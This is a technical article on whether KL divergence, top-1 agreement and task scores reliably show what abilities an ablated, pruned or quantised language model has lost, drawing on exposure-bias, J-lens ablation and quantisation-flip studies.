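The predictions also worked in vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models. Across twelve target–draft pairs, covering two targets, total variation predicted greedy acceptance with mean errors of 1.1–2.4%. The errors from KL were 2.5–5.1% on mathematics and 18–22% on code. Neither measure reliably identified the fastest draft, which also depends on how quickly each model runs.

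These results are good evidence that teacher forcing measures agreement accurately, but they don't show what happens in free generation. In speculative decoding, the target model corrects the draft model at their first disagreement, just as the forced text does, so the draft model never continues from its own mistake. An ablated model writing a whole reply by itself gets no such corrections. Felicio says that measurements at single positions do not show how changes compound over free generation.

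### When the forced text corrects the errors

Suppose an ablation removes a model's ability to multiply and affects nothing else. Each test problem is a word problem with a 200-token solution, in which five tokens are the results of multiplications. The ablated model predicts those five wrongly and the other 195 correctly. Its top-1 agreement is 97.5%, but every solution it writes by itself ends in a wrong answer.

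For example, in one step of a solution, the intact model writes "23 × 47 = 1081" and then adds 19 to get 1100. On the forced text, the ablated model predicts 961 for the product, which counts as one change if each number is a single token. The forced text then supplies 1081, which the ablated model can no longer compute itself, so the model adds 19 correctly and predicts 1100, which counts as an agreement. When the ablated model generates its own text, it has to continue from 961, and correct addition gives 980.

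Mean KL can look just as harmless. Suppose the intact model gives each product a probability of 0.99, while the ablated model gives the product 0.49 and a wrong number 0.51. The KL divergence is then about 0.66 nats at each of the five positions. If the divergence is zero at the other 195 positions, the mean over all 200 is 0.016 nats, about half the value listed in llama.cpp's documentation for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B.

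The loss is easy to find in the results for individual positions. All five changes are at products, and the intact model had a large margin at each. A different ablation might change five connecting words, such as "so" to "thus", and have the same 97.5% agreement. The ablated model's solutions would then differ from the intact model's in wording and could all be correct.

First divergence can mislead in the other direction. In the earlier example, "The answer is 12" and "It is 12" are both correct, and the forced text shows only one change. But that change falls on the first token, so the number of matching tokens before it is zero, the worst possible score. Neither measure accounts for whether a changed token matters to the reader.

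### Do errors compound, or do models recover?

After the first divergence, the generated text depends on how a model continues from text it would not otherwise have had as context. Researchers have debated a similar question since the 2010s under the name "exposure bias". Teacher forcing trains a model to continue only human text, but in use the model continues its own text. One mistake could therefore create an unfamiliar context and make further mistakes more likely.

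The strongest version of this worry applies the arithmetic above to wrong tokens. If 1% of tokens are wrong, independently of each other, only 37% of 100-token texts contain no wrong token, and the share shrinks exponentially with length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and rejects it. Apart from assuming independence, the formula is sound for exact matches, because a single different token makes two texts different. Applying it to correctness also assumes that every wrong token makes the answer wrong, whatever comes after it.

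*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends that further step by arguing that a model cannot take back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. A model can't delete a token during ordinary generation, but it can write a correction afterwards, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did in McKenzie and colleagues' steering experiment.

Measurements on older models have given conflicting answers. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrow a result from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. Let $\epsilon$ be a model's average error per token when it reads the expert's text, and $T$ the length of the text it generates. The total error on the model's own text then lies between

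$$T\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad T^2\epsilon$$

The lower figure assumes that errors don't accumulate. In the worst case, each of the $T$ steps has a chance $\epsilon$ of an error that ruins up to $T$ later steps, which gives the upper figure.

They measure error at each position by the KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's. If the intact model is the expert, this is the same per-position KL as in an ablation study. Their expert was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and they compared a small GPT-2 model with it on continuations of 20,000 prompts. Accumulated error grew faster than linearly with length, and they describe the growth as nearly quadratic. Over the whole continuation, the total was 61% above the no-accumulation figure for greedy decoding and 39% above it for sampling at a temperature of 1. Errors therefore compounded, but far less than in the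 worst case, where the total for a text of several hundred tokens would be several hundred times the no-accumulation figure.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found little sign that errors accumulate as a model generates text. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue either human text or its own. If errors accumulate, the continuations of human text should be better, and the gap should widen as the preceding text gets longer. But scores for overlap with real Wikipedia text differed by less than half a percent, and the gap did not grow steadily as the preceding text went from 20 to 60 words. The model even wrote fairly good sentences after human text with its words shuffled, an ability they call self-recovery.

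Recovery was also limited in their data. Scores were 6% higher after human text than after shuffled text when the preceding passage was 20 words long, and 10% higher when it was 60. A model may therefore recover well from its own ordinary output but less well from badly damaged text. An ablated model could produce either kind of text.

The two studies also measured different things. A score for overlap with real text shows whether a model has returned to plausible prose, not whether it has dropped a false statement. The model in the multiplication example writes perfectly good prose after 961 and never recovers the right answer. Arbuzov and colleagues make a similar distinction between minor slips, such as a synonym, and errors at "key tokens", after which the model continues fluently from a wrong commitment. Their formula for the chance of a correct text is

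$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens with an error rate of $e_{\text{key}}$, and the others have a much lower rate, $e_{\text{non}}$.

Separating the two kinds of token does not by itself raise the predicted chance of success for a long text. Five key tokens with a 10% error rate and 195 tokens with no errors give a 59% chance of success, while 200 tokens with the same average error rate of 0.25% give 61%. The more optimistic predictions depend on the further assumption that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

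Majumdar (2026) argues from theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that how error accumulates depends on the task. The accumulated error has an upper bound if each part of an output depends only on nearby parts, and a lower bound if distant parts depend on one another. He also proves that occasional corrections by an ideal checker can limit the error. Forced text provides such a correction at every token, so agreement measured on it is least informative about tasks where the end depends on the beginning, such as a long calculation.

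### The effect of one changed token

A more direct approach is to change one token and see what follows. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) did this with base models and their fine-tuned versions, not with ablated models. Both models started from the same prompt and decoded greedily until their top tokens first differed. On school mathematics problems, Zhou took the first disagreement that involved a word or number with some content and made two copies of the text up to that point, adding the fine-tuned model's token to one and the base model's token to the other. The fine-tuned model then completed both copies, and Zhou scored only what it wrote after the added token.

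| Fine-tuned model | Disagreements tested | Accuracy after its own token | Accuracy after the base model's token | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 1,120 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 3.2 points (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Tulu Final | 1,243 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 2.5 points (0.5 to 4.5) |

So a single token at a point of disagreement can affect whether the final answer is right, but the net effect was only about three answers in a hundred. More answers than that may have changed, because any that went from wrong to right would cancel out others that went from right to wrong.

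The experiment probably understates the effect an ablation could have. The fine-tuned model wrote the rest of the solution in both copies, so it had to handle only one foreign token. An ablated model that diverges from the intact model's text is still ablated at the next token and can make the same kind of error again. In the multiplication example, the intact model might correct 961, but the ablated model couldn't compute the right product.

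Zhou's design would separate these two effects in an ablation study. At the first position where the two models' top-1 tokens differ, the experimenter would insert either the intact model's token or the ablated model's, then have each model complete both versions. If the intact model reaches the right answer from both tokens and the ablated model fails from both, the ablated model's later predictions caused the failure, not the first differing token.

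The first disagreement between the models in a reply is also unusual. Zhou combined the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other, and measured how much more the fine-tuned late layers favoured the fine-tuned model's token when the early layers were also fine-tuned. This effect was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first. Studying only the first disagreement in each reply may therefore give a distorted picture of the others.

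### What to measure in free generation

A study that makes claims about generated text should have both models generate their own replies to the same prompts, with the same decoding rule and length limit. The most important measure is whether the replies complete the task in the prompt. Evidence from task scores is in the next section. For questions with a definite answer, comparing only the final answers avoids counting a harmless change of wording as a failure.

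Repetition and vocabulary in generated text reveal kinds of damage that comparisons on forced text miss. A common measure of repetition is the share of four-token sequences that have already occurred in the reply. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the same unablated model had a share of 0.90 with greedy decoding and 0.19 with sampling. The decoding rule can have a larger effect than many ablations, so an ablated model's repetition rate is hard to interpret without the intact model's rate under the same rule. Reply length and the number of replies that reach the length limit are also useful to record, since an ablated model may fail to stop.

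Their comparison of errors on two kinds of text also applies to ablation. The experimenter measures mean KL from the intact to the ablated model twice, once on the intact model's replies and once on the ablated model's replies. If the mean is 0.02 nats on the first set and 0.06 on the second, the two models differ three times as much on the ablated model's own text, which suggests that its errors compound. A ratio near 1 is less informative, because two models can agree closely on text that has become a loop. The repetition rate shows whether the text is looping.

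Two replies sampled from the intact model for the same prompt already differ, so comparing sampled replies requires an additional baseline. The experimenter can sample several replies to each prompt from both models, compare the rates of correct answers, refusals or repetition, and check whether the gap between the models is larger than the gap between two sets of replies from the intact model.

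## What the measures show about lost abilities

A mean KL of 0.01 nats and a top-1 agreement of 99% indicate that an ablation did little harm only if three assumptions hold, and each of them can fail. The scored text must resemble the text the model will process in use, the average must not hide a severe loss at a few positions, and a given amount of change must do about as much harm in one altered model as in another.

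### Whether the scored text resembles use

Mean KL depends on the mix of material in the forced text. Suppose an ablation causes a mean KL of 0.01 nats on prose and 0.50 on arithmetic. On a collection that is 99% prose and 1% arithmetic, the mean is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 0.015 nats. For someone whose own texts are 60% prose and 40% arithmetic, the mean is 0.206 nats, almost 14 times as high.

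Quantisation also affects some tasks much more than others, so a single figure for how much it changes a model would describe individual tasks poorly. Dutta and colleagues compared several Llama 2 and Yi models with quantised copies and counted how many answers flipped between correct and incorrect. One 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. When the models had to write out their answers, 8-bit and 4-bit copies flipped 12–30% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 2–4% on TriviaQA (general knowledge).

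KL is a much better guide when it is measured on the task itself. Dutta and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over every token of every answer option in MMLU. Across their quantised models, this average had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the share of flips. Anyone who knows what task an ablated model will be used for should therefore score it on text from that task.

In ablation research, though, the experimenter often doesn't know what the component does, so they can't be sure that the text exercises it. Using varied text helps, provided that the experimenter reports the results for each kind separately. Averaging all the results together would bring back the problem in the arithmetic example.

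### An ablation that removes two-step reasoning

An average can hide a severe loss of ability, even when the text is varied. The best example is an ablation experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026). The paper identifies internal representations that a model can put into words and investigates what else the model uses them for.

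Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the vocabulary. Moving the internal vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later in the text. To find these directions, they measured how a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer's vector at that position and later ones, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

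$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output matrix gives one direction per token. Usually only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a few such directions, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's internal vectors.

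The ablation, which they ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. Run the intact model on the text and list its ten most likely next tokens at each position.
2. At each position, in each of a band of layers, find the ten most active J-lens directions, sparing any whose token is on that list.
3. Remove the residual stream's component along each of those directions and continue the run.

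The removed directions therefore vary by position, unlike in the single-direction ablations described earlier. The researchers used light, medium and heavy ablations, which differ in how many layers the band covers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium band.

One test of the ablated model used two-step questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, without writing the word, and then recall how many legs a spider has. The intact model answered nearly all of them correctly. Ablation reduced its accuracy substantially, and heavy ablation reduced it almost to zero.

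They also ran the ablated model on documents like those used in training and measured top-1 agreement with the intact model. At most positions, the ablation disturbed the prediction far less than it did on the two-step questions. It helps that the ablation spares the likely next tokens, since these include the words the intact model is about to write. But the ablation also spares "8" when the model has to answer the spider question, and the ablated model still fails, so sparing these tokens can't by itself explain the gap between the two kinds of text.

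#### Controls for the size of the change

As with other ablated directions, a random-direction control leaves open whether the size of the change explains the result. Another experiment in the paper addresses this for two-step questions. The researchers built a vector for each unstated intermediate answer, such as "China", by averaging internal vectors over prompts that imply it. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space, with 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Then they replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of another intermediate answer's vector, such as that of "France".

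Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the new intermediate on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% with the J-space part also held at its original value. The J-space part is the smaller of the two, so size can't explain its larger effect.

In a related experiment, models described their stream of consciousness while J-space directions were removed from a narrower band of layers. The ablation sharply reduced the share of responses with language about experience in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Control perturbations of the same norm left that share near its usual level.

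#### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then scored the ablated model on fourteen tasks and used an intact smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a reference.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heavy setting | MMLU, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Score falls well below that of intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, TriviaQA, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarising, writing sonnets |
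| Depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning | GSM8K with written steps holds up much better than GSM8K answered directly (counted as two tasks) |

MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but the model chooses from listed answers on MMLU and has to produce its own on TriviaQA. After this ablation the model could no longer answer two-step questions, yet top-1 agreement on ordinary documents and accuracy on MMLU, a common combination of checks, would have shown little damage.

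The GSM8K results matter for the choice of forced text because a model that writes "23 × 47 = 1081" can read the intermediate result back instead of holding it internally. A forced text made of worked solutions also supplies every intermediate result, so it would understate the effect of this ablation. Questions that require an immediate answer, scored at the answer token, would show the loss.

#### Why ordinary prediction survives

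Two further experiments help explain how one ablation can have such different effects. In the first, the model read a Spanish passage that never named the language. While the model read the question that followed, the researchers replaced the J-lens component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages, although "Spanish" was about equally active in the J-space for all these tasks.

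The second experiment used text with lines of roughly equal width. When the model continued the text, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and it broke lines in about the right place. Replacing any J-space number in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

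A model can therefore use information about a text's language or width to continue the text without going through the J-space, but it does go through the J-space to answer a question about that information. Most positions in an ordinary document require only continuation. Consistent with this account, in the examples the researchers show from ordinary documents, the ablation changed the prediction where the right word depended on something the text had not stated, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model instead predicted a fluent but generic alternative.

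If few positions depend on an unspoken intermediate step, a model can fail at all of them and top-1 agreement will barely fall, as with the wrong products in the multiplication example. Averaging over all positions hides the loss in KL too, but KL detects it on text that requires the ability. The paper also uses KL to compare the J-lens with two older methods for finding an intermediate step's direction. On two-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL, as removing the direction that either older method found.

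The two-step set had 50 prompts, enough to tell a score near the ceiling from one near zero but not to measure the partial losses precisely. Sonnet 4.5's weights are private, so outside researchers would have to repeat the ablation on open models.

### Whether the changes help or harm

Even when the text is representative and the average doesn't hide large changes concentrated in a small part of it, KL divergence and top-1 agreement don't distinguish corrections of the intact model's mistakes from new mistakes. Using them to compare harm across ablated models assumes that corrections and new mistakes occur in similar proportions in each model.

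In quantised models, the numbers of corrections and new mistakes are often surprisingly close, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

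For example, if the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, then at those rates 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 change to the right option, the model gains about 18 right answers, and if half do, it gains about 26. Dutta and colleagues find that the share is typically above a third, because the options aren't equally attractive. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, although around 50 answers have switched between right and wrong.

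Small, unsystematic disturbances produce this balance, but an ablation may not. Removing the J-space turned almost every right answer to a two-step question into a wrong one, while removing the heads that Nguyen and colleagues had selected for arithmetic mostly did the opposite.

#### Amount and direction of disagreement

Nikolić and colleagues separate the number of flips from their direction. Of $N$ test questions, let $V$ be the number that flip, which they call the volume, and let $f$ be the fraction of flips that are improvements. There are then $fV$ gains and $(1-f)V$ losses, so

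$$\text{score}_{\text{altered}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. A copy with 40 flips (answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right), half of them improvements, also scores 70%. A second copy with 40 flips, a quarter of them improvements, scores 68%. A third copy with 100 flips, 60 of them improvements, scores 72%. If KL rises with the number of flips, the third copy will have the highest KL even though it is the most accurate.

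They used this split to explain the result mentioned earlier, that KL predicts average benchmark score across all their quantised Qwen and Devstral copies but not among the copies closest to the original. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. The table shows how KL relates to the score, the number of flips and their direction:

| Rank correlation of KL with | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, nearest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, nearest 16 |
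|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Number of flips | +0.97 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
| Share of flips that are improvements | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Among the copies nearest the original, KL still tracked how many answers flipped, but it was a poor guide to whether those flips were improvements. Among heavily compressed copies, more flips go with lower scores, because large disturbances mostly do harm. Nikolić and colleagues also tried 14 variants, including the median and 99th percentile of KL, perplexity, top-1 agreement, longer contexts, and KL on responses to a mixture of instructions, code and mathematics. None correlated significantly with score among the nearest copies.

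KL was no better at predicting whether a single answer was correct. On a set of programming problems, five of the Qwen copies had a KL only 1.08 to 1.22 times as high on the problems they failed as on those they solved. The researchers also paired each of five copies with a more heavily compressed copy. For each pair, they looked at the 163 to 190 problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

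#### How far the result reaches

The missing correlation is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the nearest group at a KL below which the correlation with score was not significant (0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral). When they instead selected the copies that scored at least 99% as well as the original, they found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This avoids the circularity, but any correlation with score weakens when the scores hardly differ.

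Benchmark noise could account for much of the remaining differences in scores. Two of the Devstral copies come from different publishers but use the same 6-bit format and have the same KL, 0.0027 nats, yet their average scores are 0.711 and 0.697. That gap is two thirds of the range of scores in the nearest group. If two nearly identical copies can differ this much, no measure could rank the group reliably. The 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations, −0.53 to +0.54 and −0.63 to +0.33, are also wide enough to include a moderate relationship. The safest conclusion is that a small difference in KL between two mildly altered models is not a reason to expect a difference in ability.

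Commercial interest is another reason to want a replication. All four researchers work at ByteShape, which publishes quantised models and made 10 of the 28 Qwen copies and 8 of the 41 Devstral ones. The Qwen copy with the highest score is a ByteShape model, and it has the second-highest KL in the nearest group. A buyer who ranked that group by KL would place this model near the bottom, so ByteShape benefits if buyers stop using KL this way. But the paper prints the KL and average score of every copy, so readers can check the main pattern.

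#### Equal divergence, opposite results

Felicio reports a sharper case, in which she pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, while Wanda also takes into account the size of the activations each weight multiplies. On GSM8K text, both copies had a KL of 0.10 nats from the original model and nearly the same rate of top-1 changes. When the copies had to solve the problems themselves, the magnitude-pruned one scored 33.3 percentage points below the original model, and the Wanda one scored 4.8 points above it.

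By the formula above, the two copies must differ in how many final answers flipped, in the direction of the flips, or in both. Felicio doesn't trace the cause. The copies' predictions may have changed on different kinds of token, such as numbers in one case and connecting words in the other. Magnitude pruning may also have left the model less able to continue from its own mistakes, which the forced text would have corrected. One pair of copies of one small model can't show how often such gaps occur, but it is enough to rule out any general conversion from KL or top-1 agreement into points of accuracy.

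### When a large divergence does little harm

At least for quantisation, a large KL is better evidence that a model has lost abilities than a small KL is that it has kept them. Among the more heavily compressed copies that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between KL and score was −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. The least altered Devstral copy had a KL of 0.0008 nats and an average score of 0.696. Other Devstral copies scored 0.658 at 0.27 nats, 0.348 at 1.28 nats and 0.089 at 3.52 nats. No copy with a KL above 1 nat kept two thirds of the original ability.

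Moderate divergences are harder to interpret, particularly when they come from different models. *Accuracy is Not Enough* uses total variation to compare 4-bit copies of several models with their originals. The copies are in two llama.cpp formats. Q4_0 treats all weights alike, while Q4_K keeps more bits for the sensitive parts of the network. The table lists the PIQA results in order of total variation. The last column is calculated from the formula of Nikolić and colleagues.

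| Copy | Total variation | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped | Flips that were improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Q4_K | 0.009 | −1.2 | 3.26% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, Q4_0 | 0.030 | −1.9 | 4.08% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K | 0.052 | −0.2 | 2.72% | 46% |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_K | 0.136 | +0.3 | 3.43% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_0 | 0.215 | −0.1 | 4.08% | 49% |
| Teuken-7B, Q4_0 | 0.560 | −0.2 | 4.84% | 48% |

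The two copies with the smallest total variation lost the most accuracy. The Teuken copy in the last row moved more than half of the probability to other tokens and lost almost no accuracy. But within each model, the copy with the higher total variation had more flips, so the measure works better for comparing copies of one model than copies of different models.

The paper measured total variation only at the first token after the prompt, which ends in "Answer:", whereas accuracy depends on which of two complete answers the model assigns the higher probability. This helps explain the Teuken result, because probability can move between many possible first words without favouring either answer. The paper proves more generally that grouping tokens into answers can reduce the total variation between two models but never increase it. A total variation of 0.56 over the vocabulary is therefore compatible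 with a much smaller one over the two answers.

A large divergence can also come from a change of style. When the Anthropic researchers removed J-space directions during story writing, the models used much less language about feelings and sensations, but the graded quality of the stories fell only slightly. Divergence would reveal that the ablation changed the writing, but grading is needed to measure how much worse it became. Treating divergence as harm also assumes that the intact model's prediction was better, which is false for Felicio's Wanda copy on mathematics.

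### Changes that accuracy misses

Accuracy is still not a sufficient test on its own. The Teuken copy that lost 0.2 points on PIQA changed the correctness of about 89 of the 1,838 answers, and someone who relied on the original model for any of those 89 would notice. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda. As they removed more weights, accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but the number of answers that flipped between right and wrong rose steadily. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their counts by 20–40%.

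Accuracy can even stay constant when the model has no relevant ability to lose. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, *Accuracy is Not Enough* finds that Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B answered "True" to every question at every precision from 16 bits down to 2. They scored 62.2% each time because 62.2% of the correct answers are "True", and there were no flips. A measure that depends only on the chosen answer can't detect any change in such a model, but KL and total variation can.

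Some evidence also suggests that differences in fidelity matter to users even when accuracy doesn't change. Dutta and colleagues gave their quantised models the 80 two-turn conversations in MT-Bench and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Models with many flips wrote noticeably worse replies than the originals, and the grades correlated strongly with the share of flips. Multiple-choice accuracy would not have shown this decline. The study used models from 2023 and 2024 and one automated judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

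Fidelity measures can't replace task scores. *Accuracy is Not Enough* states that its divergence measures do not establish whether a model is correct, well calibrated or safe, or how good users find it.

### Reading KL, agreement and task scores together

The table below applies when the intact and ablated models have been run on the same forced text and have also generated their own answers to the same test questions. "Low" and "high" are relative to the noise floor and to matched control ablations of the same model, because no fixed threshold works for every model and text.

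| Mean KL | Top-1 agreement | Task score | Likely explanation | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Unchanged | The ablation has little effect on this text and task | Score other kinds of text, including questions that need an unspoken intermediate step and an immediate answer |
| Low | High | Falls | The loss affects a few positions, or errors compound in the model's own text | Read the positions with the highest KL, and measure KL again on the ablated model's replies |
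| Low | Lower than in controls with the same KL | Unchanged | The top token changes where two tokens were nearly tied | Check the margin at each change, with the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic |
| High | High | Unchanged | The model has become more or less confident without changing its first choices | Sample replies at a temperature of 1 and compare their scores with those from greedy decoding |
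| High | Low | Unchanged | Wording or format has changed, or gains and losses cancel | Count flips in each direction, and have people or a model grade longer replies |
| High | Low | Falls | The ablation has removed an ability or damaged the model generally | Compare unrelated tasks, and run control ablations matched in norm and in KL |
| Low or high | Low or high | Rises | The component was interfering with the task, or the selection of components fitted the test questions by chance | Repeat on new questions, and check which other tasks get worse |
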